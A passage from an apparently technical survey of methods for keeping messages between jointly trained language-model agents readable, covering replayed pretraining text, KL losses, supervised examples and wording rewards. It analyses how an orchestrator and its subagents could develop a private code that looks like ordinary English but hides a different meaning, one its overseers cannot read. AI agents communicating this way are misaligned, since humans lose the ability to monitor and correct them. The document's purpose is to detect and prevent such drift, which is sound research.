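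*Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced an "Agent Swarm", in which the model splits a complex task into sub-problems and runs them concurrently. Drift between copies would matter in such a system, but K2's use of a PTX loss is no evidence that K2.5 kept it. It is also unclear how common the practice is among other developers.

Some developers mix in old data at the fine-tuning stage instead. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuned version of Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public. The training mixture included part of that data, along with new text and reasoning traces that the unmodified model had generated. The aim was to preserve the model's chat, instruction-following and reasoning abilities. Such instruction data is more like a briefing than a web page is.

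In a smaller experiment, *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) trained a language-model agent by reinforcement learning while relying on the same model to do two other jobs from prompts alone. As training went on, the model became worse at following those prompts, until the score collapsed to zero in every run. Adding a penalty for diverging from the initial model on those two jobs prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the longer training did not significantly improve final performance.

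### How much text, and from where

The weight from InstructGPT won't transfer directly to another system, because a suitable γ depends on the scale of the rewards and on whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens. Ouyang and colleagues also found that different benchmarks needed different weights. A developer could start with a γ that makes the two gradients similar in size, then try several values above and below it.

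Research on fine-tuning gives a better idea of how much text might be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning runs on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, using text from 12 domains. They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on the pretraining data, and found that this formula predicts the loss after fine-tuning:

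*L* = *L*₀ + *A* · *D*^*b* / ((1 + *Bp*) · *N*)^*a* + *E*

Here *L*₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and *p* the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The other constants are fitted separately for each domain.

In this formula, adding pretraining text has the same effect on forgetting as enlarging the model. For GitHub code, *B* is 1,512, so with *p* = 1% the model forgets as little as one 16 times its size would without the added text, and the middle term falls by 82%. By the same calculation, the term falls by 96% for mathematics exercises and by about half for Wikipedia, which is closer to the pretraining data.

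Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% of pretraining data prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set. Their formula implies that a little forgetting remains, because *E* stays at about 0.05 in nearly every domain however much text one adds. More importantly, the 1% figure applies to fine-tuning, where both kinds of text have the same loss function and the share alone sets the balance. In reinforcement learning the balance also depends on γ and on the rewards, and InstructGPT used eight times as many pretraining examples as episodes. The result suggests that a small amount of pretraining text may prevent much of the forgetting, but not that 1% of a reinforcement-learning batch would be enough.

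Many developers start from an open model whose pretraining data is secret, so they can't mix it into training. They can instead have the model generate the text before training begins. In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2026) gave a model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue from there. They then fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a small model with public pretraining data, on mathematics problems together with various kinds of added text.

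| Text added to the mathematics data | Average score on earlier abilities | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 29.50 | 1.59 |
| None | 23.55 | 29.49 |
| Original pretraining text, equal amount | 24.73 | 15.09 |
| Starting model's own answers to the same problems | 25.05 | 19.71 |
| Starting model's free text, equal amount | 27.38 | 26.00 |
| Starting model's free text, one tenth as much | 27.59 | 28.43 |

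The model's own free text did better than real pretraining text on both measures, and a tenth of the amount was enough. Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that real pretraining text may be too noisy. The model's own answers to the mathematics problems did poorly because many were wrong, so the model was learning conflicting answers to the same question. A developer who replays the starting checkpoint's briefings for the training tasks would face a milder form of this problem. Those briefings cover the right situations, but they also train the orchestrator to keep dividing the work the old way.

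In a second experiment, Bansal and Sanghavi fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical questions. Mixing in free text preserved the model's mathematics scores, but on GPQA it recovered only 1 of the 5.6 points that plain fine-tuning had lost.

How well replayed text prevents forgetting depends on the loss as well as the text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared the next-token loss with a KL loss on the same kind of replayed text. The KL loss trains the model to match the starting model's whole distribution over next tokens, not just to predict the one token that came next. They taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write code in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Because Llama's pretraining data isn't public, they replayed either text the model had generated or pretraining data from a different model. The KL loss nearly eliminated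 forgetting with both. The next-token loss on the other model's data caused more forgetting than adding no text, possibly because Llama then had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text.

This favors either self-generated text or the KL form of the loss for a developer without the original pretraining data. A system that already has a KL penalty keeps the reference model in memory, so the KL form needs few additional components. Marek and colleagues used a replay batch a quarter the size of the task batch. They also found that very small models trained on very large amounts of text had no spare capacity and could learn new material only by losing some of the old. Most of their models had fewer than 50 million parameters.

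Self-generated text should come from the frozen starting checkpoint, because samples from the current model would reinforce any drift that had already happened. A person should also check a sample of this text, because training on it will preserve the starting model's faults as well as its strengths.

### What a low text loss guarantees

Let *P* be the distribution from which the anchor data comes, and *H*(*P*) its entropy, which is the lowest average loss that any model could achieve on it. The model's average loss on the data is its cross-entropy. Writing −log π(*x*) as −log *P*(*x*) + log(*P*(*x*)/π(*x*)) and averaging over *P* gives

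cross-entropy = *H*(*P*) + KL(*P* ‖ π)

If training keeps the cross-entropy at or below *C*, then

KL(*P* ‖ π) ≤ *C* − *H*(*P*)

A low loss on the anchor data limits how far the model can move from that data. The divergence is measured from human text to the model, as in Sullivan and Koller's theorem that supervised training bounds drift. The entropy of web text is unknown but doesn't change during training, so any rise in the loss on held-out documents equals the rise in divergence. If the text is sampled from the starting model, its entropy is the starting model's loss on those samples, so the developer can measure the divergence itself, not only its rise.

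The bound limits only the average divergence over the anchor data, which consists of web documents rather than delegation briefings. If the average is 0.001 nats per token and one token in 100,000 belongs to a passage resembling a briefing, the divergence on those passages could be as high as 100 nats per token without breaking the bound. If the anchor data has no such passages, the bound does not restrict briefings. A real briefing follows a system prompt, a research question and perhaps some search results, so a model can easily distinguish it from a web page. The model could therefore write normal English in documents and a private code in briefings. Since the same weights produce both, practice on documents may well help to keep briefings grammatical, but that depends on how training generalizes and does not follow from the bound.

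Putting readable briefings into the anchor data would help, though less than one might expect. Suppose the orchestrator produces briefings like those in the data 10% of the time and uses a private code otherwise. Its divergence from the data is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats per briefing. For a 200-token briefing, that adds at most about 0.012 nats per token, which would be easy to overlook on a loss curve. The loss heavily penalizes the model for abandoning ordinary briefings altogether, but it doesn't directly penalize what else the model writes. The KL penalty does, though only weakly, which is a reason to keep both.

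A loss on briefings alone also doesn't stop the receiver from learning to interpret them differently. To preserve the usual meaning of "list the run-outs", the data would have to show the request followed by a list of run-outs. Training on such examples of delegated work is closer to the supervised losses on task dialogues that researchers have combined with reinforcement learning in other ways.

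### When text loss stays flat and briefings drift

When this method fails, the briefings typically change meaning while the loss on held-out text stays flat. In the invented case where "list the run-outs" has come to mean "add up the extras", the loss on cricket articles could stay the same throughout training because the model still predicts those articles correctly. A developer who watched only that loss would conclude that the language was safe, but the partner-swap test would show that it wasn't.

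If the loss stays flat, it might have done so even without the added text. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning across several tasks and model families. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, mainly because the model learns from text it has just written, not because of KL regularization. To find out what the text term contributes, a developer needs a second run with γ = 0, and should compare the two runs on held-out loss, task success and the partner-swap test.

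If the held-out loss rises, a larger γ or more varied text may fix it. If the loss is flat but a new receiver can't do the work, raising γ mostly strengthens a constraint the model already satisfies. It would make more sense to replace some of the web documents with instructions, briefings and the work that followed from them.

None of these studies measured messages between models or checked whether a receiver did the subtask in its briefing. The benefit to general abilities is well supported, at least in fine-tuning. For delegation, the method is a low-overhead precaution against losing ordinary English, but there is no direct evidence yet that it preserves subtask structure.

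## Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

Web documents contain almost no briefings, so a developer can use examples of the messages themselves as anchor data. One example might pair a research question and the evidence so far with the briefing that a careful person would write next. Another might pair a briefing with the searches and report that carry it out. The developer can alternate supervised fine-tuning on these examples with reinforcement learning, or add the two losses together.

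The experiments on messages used small networks, in 2020 and 2025. Recent work on language models applies the same idea to the reasoning of single models, to improve accuracy rather than readability.

### The procedure

In a delegating system, the alternating version has five steps:

1. Collect examples for both the orchestrator and the subinstances, and set some aside for testing.
2. Fine-tune the model on the examples until its loss on the held-out ones stops falling.
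3. Run a block of reinforcement-learning updates on the task reward.
4. Run a block of supervised updates on the examples.
5. Measure task success, the held-out loss and success with a new receiver, then return to step 3.

In the summed version, every update works towards both goals by maximising

*J* = E[*R*] + λ · E over examples (*c*, *y*) of log π(*y* | *c*)

Here *c* is the model's context when it starts to write, *y* is the example text, and λ sets the strength of the supervised term. Because the probability depends on *c*, this term, unlike the pretraining term, trains the model in the situations where it delegates.

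The two-message game described earlier shows why both roles need examples. There, *a* is the probability that the sender uses the ordinary phrase, and *b* the probability that the receiver does what the phrase ordinarily means. With examples for both roles, the slopes of the objective become

2*b* − 1 + λ/*a* for the sender, and 2*a* − 1 + λ/*b* for the receiver

A reversed code, in which "push red" means push blue, can persist only where both slopes are zero. This requires *a* = *b* and 2*a*² − *a* + λ = 0, which has no real solution when λ exceeds 1/8, so training above that weight leads back to ordinary usage from any starting point. If only the sender has examples, the reversed code persists up to λ = 1/2. The sender then uses the ordinary phrase a fraction λ of the time, and the receiver still reads every phrase in reverse. The exact thresholds apply only to this small game, and the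 supervised term can restore ordinary usage only for phrases that the examples cover.

People can write the examples for supervised fine-tuning, but recent methods mostly use a stronger model. The cheapest source is the system's own successful attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1's recipe uses them for a supervised stage between two rounds of reinforcement learning. *Language-Driven Coordination and Learning in Multi-Agent Simulation Environments* (2025) suggests a similar approach for messages, in which agents imitate those from high-scoring episodes.

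Fine-tuning on the system's own successful attempts is risky for jointly trained messages. In the invented case where "list the run-outs" has come to mean "add up the extras", most successful attempts contain the misused phrase, and imitating them would entrench the misuse. A developer who reuses the system's own briefings should keep only those that an untrained receiver can carry out.

### Supervised self-play in 2020

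Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, introduced the term "supervised self-play" for any training that combines imitation of expert examples with updates on a shared reward. They reasoned that the language they wanted had to both agree with the examples and work in the task.

The experiments used two games. In the object game, a speaker sees an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and describes it in six words from a vocabulary of 60. The listener has to reconstruct the object. The target language assigns one word to each value. In the image game, the speaker describes a photograph and the listener has to pick it out from a set of ten. The target language is the English of human-written photo captions, limited to a vocabulary of 100 words.

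Lowe and colleagues scored the trained listener by pairing it with an expert speaker of the target language on new inputs. The score therefore measures whether the listener still understands the target language, but not whether the trained speaker still uses it.

Their main finding was that supervision worked best when it came before self-play. In the object game, the listener needed the fewest examples to reach 95% accuracy when all of them came before self-play. In the image game, with 10,000 examples in total, accuracy was also highest when supervision came first. Many researchers at the time had hoped to let agents invent a language and then translate it into a human one, and this result was evidence against that approach.

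A small version of the object game, with one property and ten values, shows the reason. The examples covered only some of the words. When supervision came first, self-play assigned the remaining words to the remaining values, because using two words for one value loses reward. When self-play came first, the later examples corrected only the words they contained. Some of these then conflicted with uncorrected words, and the pair could no longer solve the task. A delegating language model already knows English when joint training begins, so it resembles the supervision-first case, which worked better. But the result suggests that if a private code has formed, late supervised training may repair only the briefings that resemble its examples.

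Putting supervision first was not enough by itself. In the image game, Lowe and colleagues compared several schedules that start with supervision or mix it in throughout:

- A single switch from supervision to self-play did much worse than the other schedules.
- Choosing at random between a supervised and a self-play update at each step did better, as did alternating in fixed blocks. Most of the block lengths they tried were between 30 and 70 updates.
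- Freezing the speaker after its initial supervised training slightly improved the listener's understanding of English, but the pair did poorly in self-play. Freezing the speaker only some of the time was a compromise.

The differences among the mixed schedules were small, and the researchers doubted that the same ranking would hold elsewhere. Developers of language-model systems more often train one side and freeze the other. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes updating only the orchestrator as the most common and least resource-intensive arrangement.

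With alternating blocks, performance with the expert speaker usually fell after a block of self-play and rose after the next supervised block, with an upward trend overall. A developer who saves checkpoints only after reinforcement-learning blocks will therefore tend to save the model when its language is at its worst. It makes sense to test a checkpoint from the end of each kind of block, and to stop training when task success and success with a new receiver have both stopped improving.

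Lowe and colleagues also trained 50 pairs from different random starting points, then trained one student model to imitate all of them. The student clearly outperformed a listener from a single pair. A majority vote among all 50 did better still, but it requires running 50 models for every answer. The student probably did better than a single listener because the pairs learn the same usage where the examples determine it and develop different habits elsewhere, so imitating all of them averages out those habits. Training 50 separate pairs would be far too expensive with large language models.

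None of these networks was pretrained on text, and each game lasted a single turn. Later work on similar games found that supervised self-play loses its effect late in training.

### When the examples are not about the task

Lazaridou and colleagues tested the summed version in their picture game, adding a loss on human captions to the speaker's game reward. The captions described the right pictures in good English, but their writers had not been trying to distinguish one picture from another. The listener had no human examples to learn from.

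| Speaker | Success with trained listener | Success with human listeners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | 10 points |
| Game reward plus caption loss, weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 23 points |
| Game reward plus caption loss, weight 1 | 90% | 69% | 21 points |
| Frozen captioner, captions chosen by their words | 92% | 81% | 11 points |
| Frozen captioner, captions chosen with a model of the listener | 83% | 86% | −3 points |

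With the lower weight, the speaker sometimes wrote strings such as "mike is jenny on the the tent". The higher weight fixed most of the grammar and raised the average log-probability of a message under an ordinary language model from −18.1 to −10.7. It did not help people understand the messages, and the trained listener still got much more from them than people did. The same annotators judged the first three speakers in the table, so those rows are directly comparable. The caption loss made the game easier to learn than the KL penalty did, but the pair apparently used much of that advantage to develop conventions that outsiders didn't share.

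The speakers in the last two rows did better with people. To build them, the researchers froze the captioner, had it produce 20 candidate captions, and trained only the part that chose which one to send. The best version predicted how a listener would respond to each candidate. People succeeded with it 86% of the time, compared with 78% for the original captioner.

The drift in word meaning described earlier, in which "tree" stood for the ground, occurred in one of these frozen systems. The speaker had learned only to choose among captions from an unchanged model. It was rewarded when the trained listener picked the right picture, so a caption with a wrong word could earn the reward if it led the listener to that picture. The meaning of messages can therefore drift even when the model that writes them is frozen, as long as training can still affect which messages are chosen.

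Lazaridou and colleagues warned that choosing among samples would work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples might not fit the situation. This is probably less of a problem now, since current models can write several relevant briefings from one prompt.

### Learning a language alongside the task

*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025), a more recent experiment, gives agents examples of both writing and reading. It trains small networks from scratch on five tasks in simple simulated worlds. In one task, four agents hunt two prey on a grid, each seeing only the five-by-five area around it. A hand-written program turns each observation into a short description such as "Prey North". The agents learn to produce these descriptions and to match them with observations, while using the task reward to learn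 how to move.

The researchers divided each loss by its value at the previous iteration before summing them, so every term stayed close to 1. The language losses therefore keep their influence even when they become small. A developer who uses this rule should probably set the weight of the reinforcement-learning loss by hand, because that loss can approach zero or turn negative, and dividing by it would then distort the update.

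Agents that learned the language outperformed agents that invented their own signals in all five tasks. In the hunting task, learning the language helped even agents that never sent a message, so part of the gain came from a better understanding of their surroundings. This is some evidence that a supervised language loss can improve task performance rather than reduce it, at least when the descriptions contain the information the task requires.

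The team also tested how agents worked with new partners, building groups of four from agents trained in up to four separate runs. Success fell only moderately for agents with a shared language, and more sharply for those with invented signals. One comparison method trained agents to send lists of numbers close to a language model's encoding of the descriptions. Their success fell about as much as that of agents with invented signals, which suggests that new partners benefit from receiving the actual words and not just something similar to them.

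The researchers also placed trained agents in an empty grid and injected messages such as "north" by hand. The agents generally became more likely to move toward the supposed prey. Their response was weak in a few cases, notably "Prey West", which the researchers attribute to these agents already tending to move left when they received no message.

The response measure exaggerates this problem. It is the probability of an action after a message divided by its probability without one, minus 1. If an agent already moves left 60% of the time, perfect obedience gives a score of only 0.67. If it starts at 10%, perfect obedience gives a score of 9. A low score can therefore mean that the agent had little room to respond rather than that it misunderstood. This also applies when a developer edits briefings, because asking for a scorecard proves little if the subinstance would have opened it anyway.

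The languages in these tasks have six to eleven words, and every message describes something the sender has seen. The experiment supports the claim that supervision can preserve word meanings, but it does not test subtask structure because no agent asks another to do anything.

### Interleaving in reasoning models

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 add supervised updates to the reinforcement learning of reasoning models. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang et al., 2025) introduced one called ReLIFT. The model attempts each mathematics question several times. If every attempt fails, ReLIFT stores the question in a buffer with a correct solution from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Once the buffer holds a full batch, ReLIFT makes one supervised update on it and then returns to reinforcement learning. Supervised updates therefore become less frequent as the model improves.

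The schedule had a large effect. When Ma and colleagues made a supervised update after every reinforcement-learning step, the run quickly collapsed, probably because the two objectives conflicted. Supervised updates every eight steps gave lower accuracy and longer answers than the buffer did. *PROPA* (2025) uses a similar approach for questions about images. It applies supervised updates only to problems on which every search path has failed, using solutions from GPT-4.1.

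Limozin, Durech and colleagues dispute the accuracy gains in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026). They found that bugs in widely used training software had weakened the supervised baselines in several papers, and reran the comparison with the bugs fixed. Both columns below use the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the two teams averaged over different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column are valid.

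| Method | Accuracy, Ma and colleagues | Accuracy, Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 46.9% | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 49.0% | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning plus a supervised loss | 48.6% | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 50.7–50.8% | 57.0% |
| ReLIFT | 52.6% | 48.8% |

Limozin and colleagues had the resources for only one run of ReLIFT, but an 8-point gap is much larger than the variation among their repeated runs. The available evidence gives developers no reason to expect higher accuracy from interleaving than from a well-executed supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning.

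These results do not show whether interleaving helps with drift, because neither team's main results include a measure of readability. They cover accuracy and, for Ma and colleagues, reward, length and the randomness of the model's choices. Returning to the examples could help because language can change during reinforcement learning, after the initial supervised stage has ended. Lowe and colleagues' single-switch schedule did badly for that reason. But imitating R1's solutions would not guarantee readable text, since people found R1's reasoning harder to follow than summaries of it.

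The bugs are also a warning for anyone who alternates the two kinds of training. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients. In one common configuration of DeepSpeed, a popular library, only the gradients from the first piece reached the optimizer, so the model learned from a fraction of its examples, with no error message. A second bug gave every piece equal weight, so tokens in shorter pieces counted for more. Fixing both raised the supervised model's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%. In a delegating system, the same bugs could make good anchor data appear not to help.

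### The costs, and how they appear in the training curves

ReLIFT used 8,640 worked solutions, which is few compared with its competitors. If a person needed 15 minutes to write each delegation and the work that follows from it, writing 8,640 examples would take 2,160 hours. A model could write first drafts for people to correct. Ma and colleagues also point out that reinforcement-learning updates are slow enough for people or an outside model to write new solutions in the meantime, though they did not try this.

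With too few examples, training loss keeps falling while held-out loss starts to rise. The examples' style can also cause problems. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that human-written solutions may be terser than a model's own reasoning or differ from it in other ways, and that small models in particular may struggle to reproduce them. Both losses would then stay high, and task success would probably fall during each supervised block.

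Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning may pull a model back towards worse solutions, because even good examples of delegation may be worse than what the system can discover for itself. In *COLLATOR* (2026), a language model learns to assign work to other models, starting from supervised examples. After that stage alone, the system scored 81.65% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 93.25% for the strongest single agent. Reinforcement learning then improved its accuracy. Returning repeatedly to the original examples might have dragged the system back towards its earlier level. Ma and colleagues saw a related effect in single models, where supervised fine-tuning made the model fail some questions it had previously answered correctly.

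This drawback appears as a drop in task success during each supervised block and a recovery during the next reinforcement-learning block. If each peak in task success is higher than the last, the drops are acceptable. If the peaks stay level, the two kinds of update are undoing each other's effects, and the developer should try shorter supervised blocks or a lower learning rate in them.

The supervised examples can go out of date when the system finds a better way to do the task. Suppose the cricket system's examples always show one briefing per match, but the system discovers an archive page that lists all five scorecards, so one briefing is enough. The loss on held-out examples rises during reinforcement learning, just as it would if the language were drifting, and each supervised block pushes the system back to sending five briefings.

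The developer can use the partner-swap test to tell the two causes apart. If an untrained receiver handles the new briefings about as well as the trained one, the language is sound and the examples are stale. The developer should then replace some of the examples with recent briefings that an untrained receiver has carried out and a person has approved. If the untrained receiver does much worse, even after allowing for its lower skill, the rising loss is more likely a sign of drift, and the old examples are still needed.

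## Rewarding readable wording

Supervised examples cover only the situations their writers thought of. During reinforcement learning, a developer can instead score the wording of every message the system writes and add that score to the task reward. The score can come from a fixed language model, a count of the words that are in the intended language, or another model acting as a judge.

The evidence comes from three settings. Lee and colleagues (2019) used small networks that sent each other messages in a translation game. DeepSeek's work on R1 (2025) concerns the reasoning of a single model. Optima (2024) trained a language model to exchange messages with a copy of itself, so it is the closest of the three to a modern delegating system.

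### Three scores and their weights

All three rewards have the same form:

total reward = *R* + λ · *S*

Here *R* is task success (1 or 0), *S* is the score for the text, and λ is its weight. The three scores are:

- likelihood: *S* = (1/*T*) · Σ log p_LM(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens), the average log-probability of the message's *T* tokens under a frozen language model
- language share: *S* = words in the target language / all words
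- judge's rating: *S* = rating / 4, for a judge that uses a scale from 0 to 4

In this invented example, an orchestrator can ask for the extras in a cricket match in three ways. Each cell gives the score, followed by the expected total reward in brackets. The weight is 0.02 for likelihood and 0.1 for each of the other two scores.

| Briefing | Task success | Average log-probability | English words | Judge's rating |
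|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to add up the extras | 80% | −2.4 (0.752) | 100% (0.900) | 4 (0.900) |
| Shorthand such as "Σ xtr" | 84% | −6.0 (0.720) | 50% (0.890) | 1 (0.865) |
| "List the run-outs", privately meaning "add up the extras" | 81% | −2.4 (0.762) | 100% (0.910) | 4 (0.910) |

The plain briefing scores higher than the shorthand once λ exceeds about 0.011 for likelihood, 0.08 for language share or 0.053 for the rating. Below those weights, the shorthand's four extra points of success outweigh what it loses for poor wording. If the shorthand gained 20 points instead of four, each threshold would be five times higher, and enforcing plain English would lower success by 20 points.

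No weight makes the plain briefing beat the private code, because the two get identical scores for wording.

Group-relative training makes the weight λ harder to interpret. Suppose all four attempts at a question succeed, and their shares of English words are 100%, 100%, 98% and 98%. Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. These are the same for any positive λ and as large as the advantages for two successes and two failures. On questions the system always solves, even a tiny weight therefore lets small differences in wording produce a full-sized update. A developer can avoid this by standardizing the task reward separately and adding the wording score afterwards.

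Some recent systems replace the weighted sum with a gate, which withholds the reward from any attempt whose text fails a check. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes both approaches in single models that reason in several languages. CURE-Med, which answers medical questions, weights correctness at 0.65, language consistency at 0.30 and format at 0.05, while M-Thinker uses a gate. A gate removes the need to choose a weight for language, but the result then depends on the quality of the check.

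### Form and meaning in the translation game

To illustrate the problem, Lee and colleagues describe a sender that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". With no constraint, it might send "floopy globber". If it were rewarded only for likely English, it could send "democracy is a political system", as long as the receiver had learned what that stood for. Only a constraint on meaning would favor something like "a pair of elephants and a large feline".

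Their experiment used the French–English–German game described earlier. Agent A learned by policy gradient: it sampled an English message, received one reward for the whole message, and made the message's tokens more probable if the reward exceeded a learned prediction of it, or less probable if it fell short. The full reward for A was

log p_B(German | message) + β_LM · log p_LM(message) + β_G · log p_G(image | message)

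The first term is the task reward. The second comes from a frozen language model that receives only the message. The third, called grounding, comes from a frozen image-retrieval model and is high when the message identifies the picture that the French caption describes.

Before joint training, the English scored 27.18 BLEU and the German 16.30. The researchers then trained the pair with and without each extra term, using four collections of text for the language model. The table gives averages over three runs.

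| Text behind the likelihood reward | English, no grounding | German, no grounding | English, with grounding | German, with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No likelihood reward | 12.38 | 24.51 | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Wikipedia articles | 21.63 | 26.88 | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| MS COCO image captions | 25.05 | 27.66 | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| Flickr30k image captions | 24.85 | 27.60 | 25.99 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 27.67 | 24.75 | 28.08 |

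The likelihood reward recovered most of the lost English quality and raised the German score by two to three points. Both improved, probably because agent B already understood English and the reward kept agent A from producing text that B had to learn from scratch. Freezing agent A also kept the English score at 27.18, but the German score reached only 22.37. A single network trained to translate directly from French to German scored 30.73.

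The likelihood reward did much less to preserve meaning. Messages trained with likelihood alone matched the human English less closely than those trained with grounding as well. Yet they were slightly more probable under an English language model, so a developer who chose between the two systems by likelihood would have picked the worse one.

Lee and colleagues also counted how often a word from the human translation appeared in A's message. The likelihood reward raised this share from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the", but only from 38% to 39% for nouns. For adjectives it fell from 32% to 21%. Adding grounding raised the share to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives. In one example, the French caption described an old man in a black jacket. With the likelihood reward alone, A's message left out "black", and so did the German translation. A's message kept the word when grounding was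 added.

Some words changed meaning altogether. One model trained on task reward alone used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development examples whose human-written English contained "child". The researchers saw such swaps less often when they added the likelihood reward, and saw none when they also added grounding.

Adding grounding to likelihood raised the English score by only 1.1 to 2.0 points, while the standard deviation across three runs was as high as 1.9. A significance test favored grounding with every language model, but it compared sentences from one typical run per condition, so it doesn't measure variation between runs. Training the language model on image captions instead of Wikipedia helped more, by about 3 points. For a delegating system, this suggests scoring briefings with a language model trained on good briefings rather than general web text.

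Grounding worked because an outside model could compare the message with an independent record of what it was supposed to mean. Briefings have no pictures, but the log of the receiver's later work could serve as that record. A developer could reward a briefing when an outside model, given only its text, picks the receiver's log from several candidates. The candidates must include different subtasks on the same match. Otherwise the outside model could identify the log from the year alone, and the jointly trained models could still use "list the run-outs" to mean "add up the extras". Nobody appears to have tested this version.

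### The language-consistency reward in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large model whose text became less readable during training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and for marking where the reasoning began and ended. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of its pretraining data. The training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, but the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep its wording close to the original model's.

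For R1 itself, DeepSeek added an initial stage of supervised training and a language reward. The supplement to the published version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes how they made the examples for the supervised stage. They sampled R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and readable formatting. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question.

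During the reinforcement learning that followed, R1 received an extra reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. The developers added this share to the other rewards without a separate weight, so writing a tenth of the words in another language lowered the total reward by 0.1.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper measures the effect of the language consistency reward on a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on the same supervised examples. Language consistency gradually fell over about 5,000 steps without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics performance was about the same in both runs, and coding was slightly worse with the reward. The supplement presents these results as curves without exact figures. The often-repeated claim that readable reasoning made R1 weaker therefore rests on a small loss on one of two benchmarks, in a smaller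 model.

The reward also left a lot of unreadable text. It uses a word count, which can detect Chinese in an English trace but not a confused English paragraph. The developers described later samples from the model trained with this reward as "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". They filtered out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, then used the rest for supervised training.

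Studies from 2026, again of single models, disagree about how much rewarding a particular language lowers accuracy. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), a reward of 1 for reasoning in the language of the question and 0 otherwise improved consistency in most languages but lowered accuracy, especially in languages with little training data. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found a smaller loss than earlier work had, after longer training in each language. *LANG* (2026) reports near-perfect consistency without the loss of accuracy, by combining a language reward with hints in the target language. Requiring English briefings should lower accuracy less than requiring Swahili reasoning, since current models are already strong in English.

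*GRPO Beyond English* also tested whether the learned habit carried over to new languages. Models rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language did so 94.9% of the time in their training languages. But when a model trained on only one language received a prompt in another, it used the training language in 51.0% of cases and the prompt's language in 35.0%. The model had thus more often learned to use a particular language than to match the prompt. Wording habits learned on research questions could likewise fail to carry over to briefings for other kinds of work, so a developer should test them on tasks outside the training set.

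### A readability term for messages between language models

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *OPTIMA*, applied a wording reward to messages between two agents, both running on the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In some tasks, each agent held part of the documents needed to answer a question. In others, one agent proposed a solution and the other criticized it. Training repeated four steps:

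1. *Generate.* The current model plays both agents and produces several conversations for each training question.
2. *Rank.* A reward scores every conversation.
3. *Select.* For supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps the best conversation for each question if it passes a threshold, then the top 70% of those. For preference training, the developer keeps pairs of messages that continue the same conversation but lead to clearly different rewards.
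4. *Train.* The model imitates the selected conversations, or learns to prefer the better message in each pair. The updated model then starts the next cycle.

A hybrid version alternates between fine-tuning and preference training. To give the first cycle enough variety, the researchers asked the starting model to write in different formats, such as JSON or lists, then fine-tuned it on the best results with the format instructions removed.

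The reward for a conversation was

*R*_task − λ_token · (tokens used / most tokens used in any attempt at the same question) + λ_loss / *L*

Here *L* is the loss of the original, untrained model on the least predictable message in the conversation. Chen and colleagues treat this loss as a proxy for readability. Using the least predictable message is sensible because an average over all messages could hide it.

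Dividing by the loss gives the largest rewards for making fluent text even more predictable. Lowering the loss from 6 to 3, which would turn near-gibberish into rough prose, adds only 0.17 to 1/*L*, while lowering it from 1 to 0.5 adds 1, although text with a loss of 1 is already very predictable. Subtracting the loss instead, or giving no reward for improvement beyond the level of ordinary briefings, would avoid this problem.

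On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where neither agent could answer alone, the hybrid version raised F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 25.9 to 74.2 compared with an untrained debate between agents. It also cut the tokens from 543.7 to 54.9. On ARC-C, which contains school science questions, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% and tokens fell from 478.0 to 88.0. On MATH, which contains competition problems, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.8% to 29.3%, with about a third of the tokens. The debating agents had no training on these tasks, so some of the gain probably comes from practice on the task rather than better communication.

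Chen and colleagues also trained each version without the readability term. Each cell below gives the result with the term, then without it.

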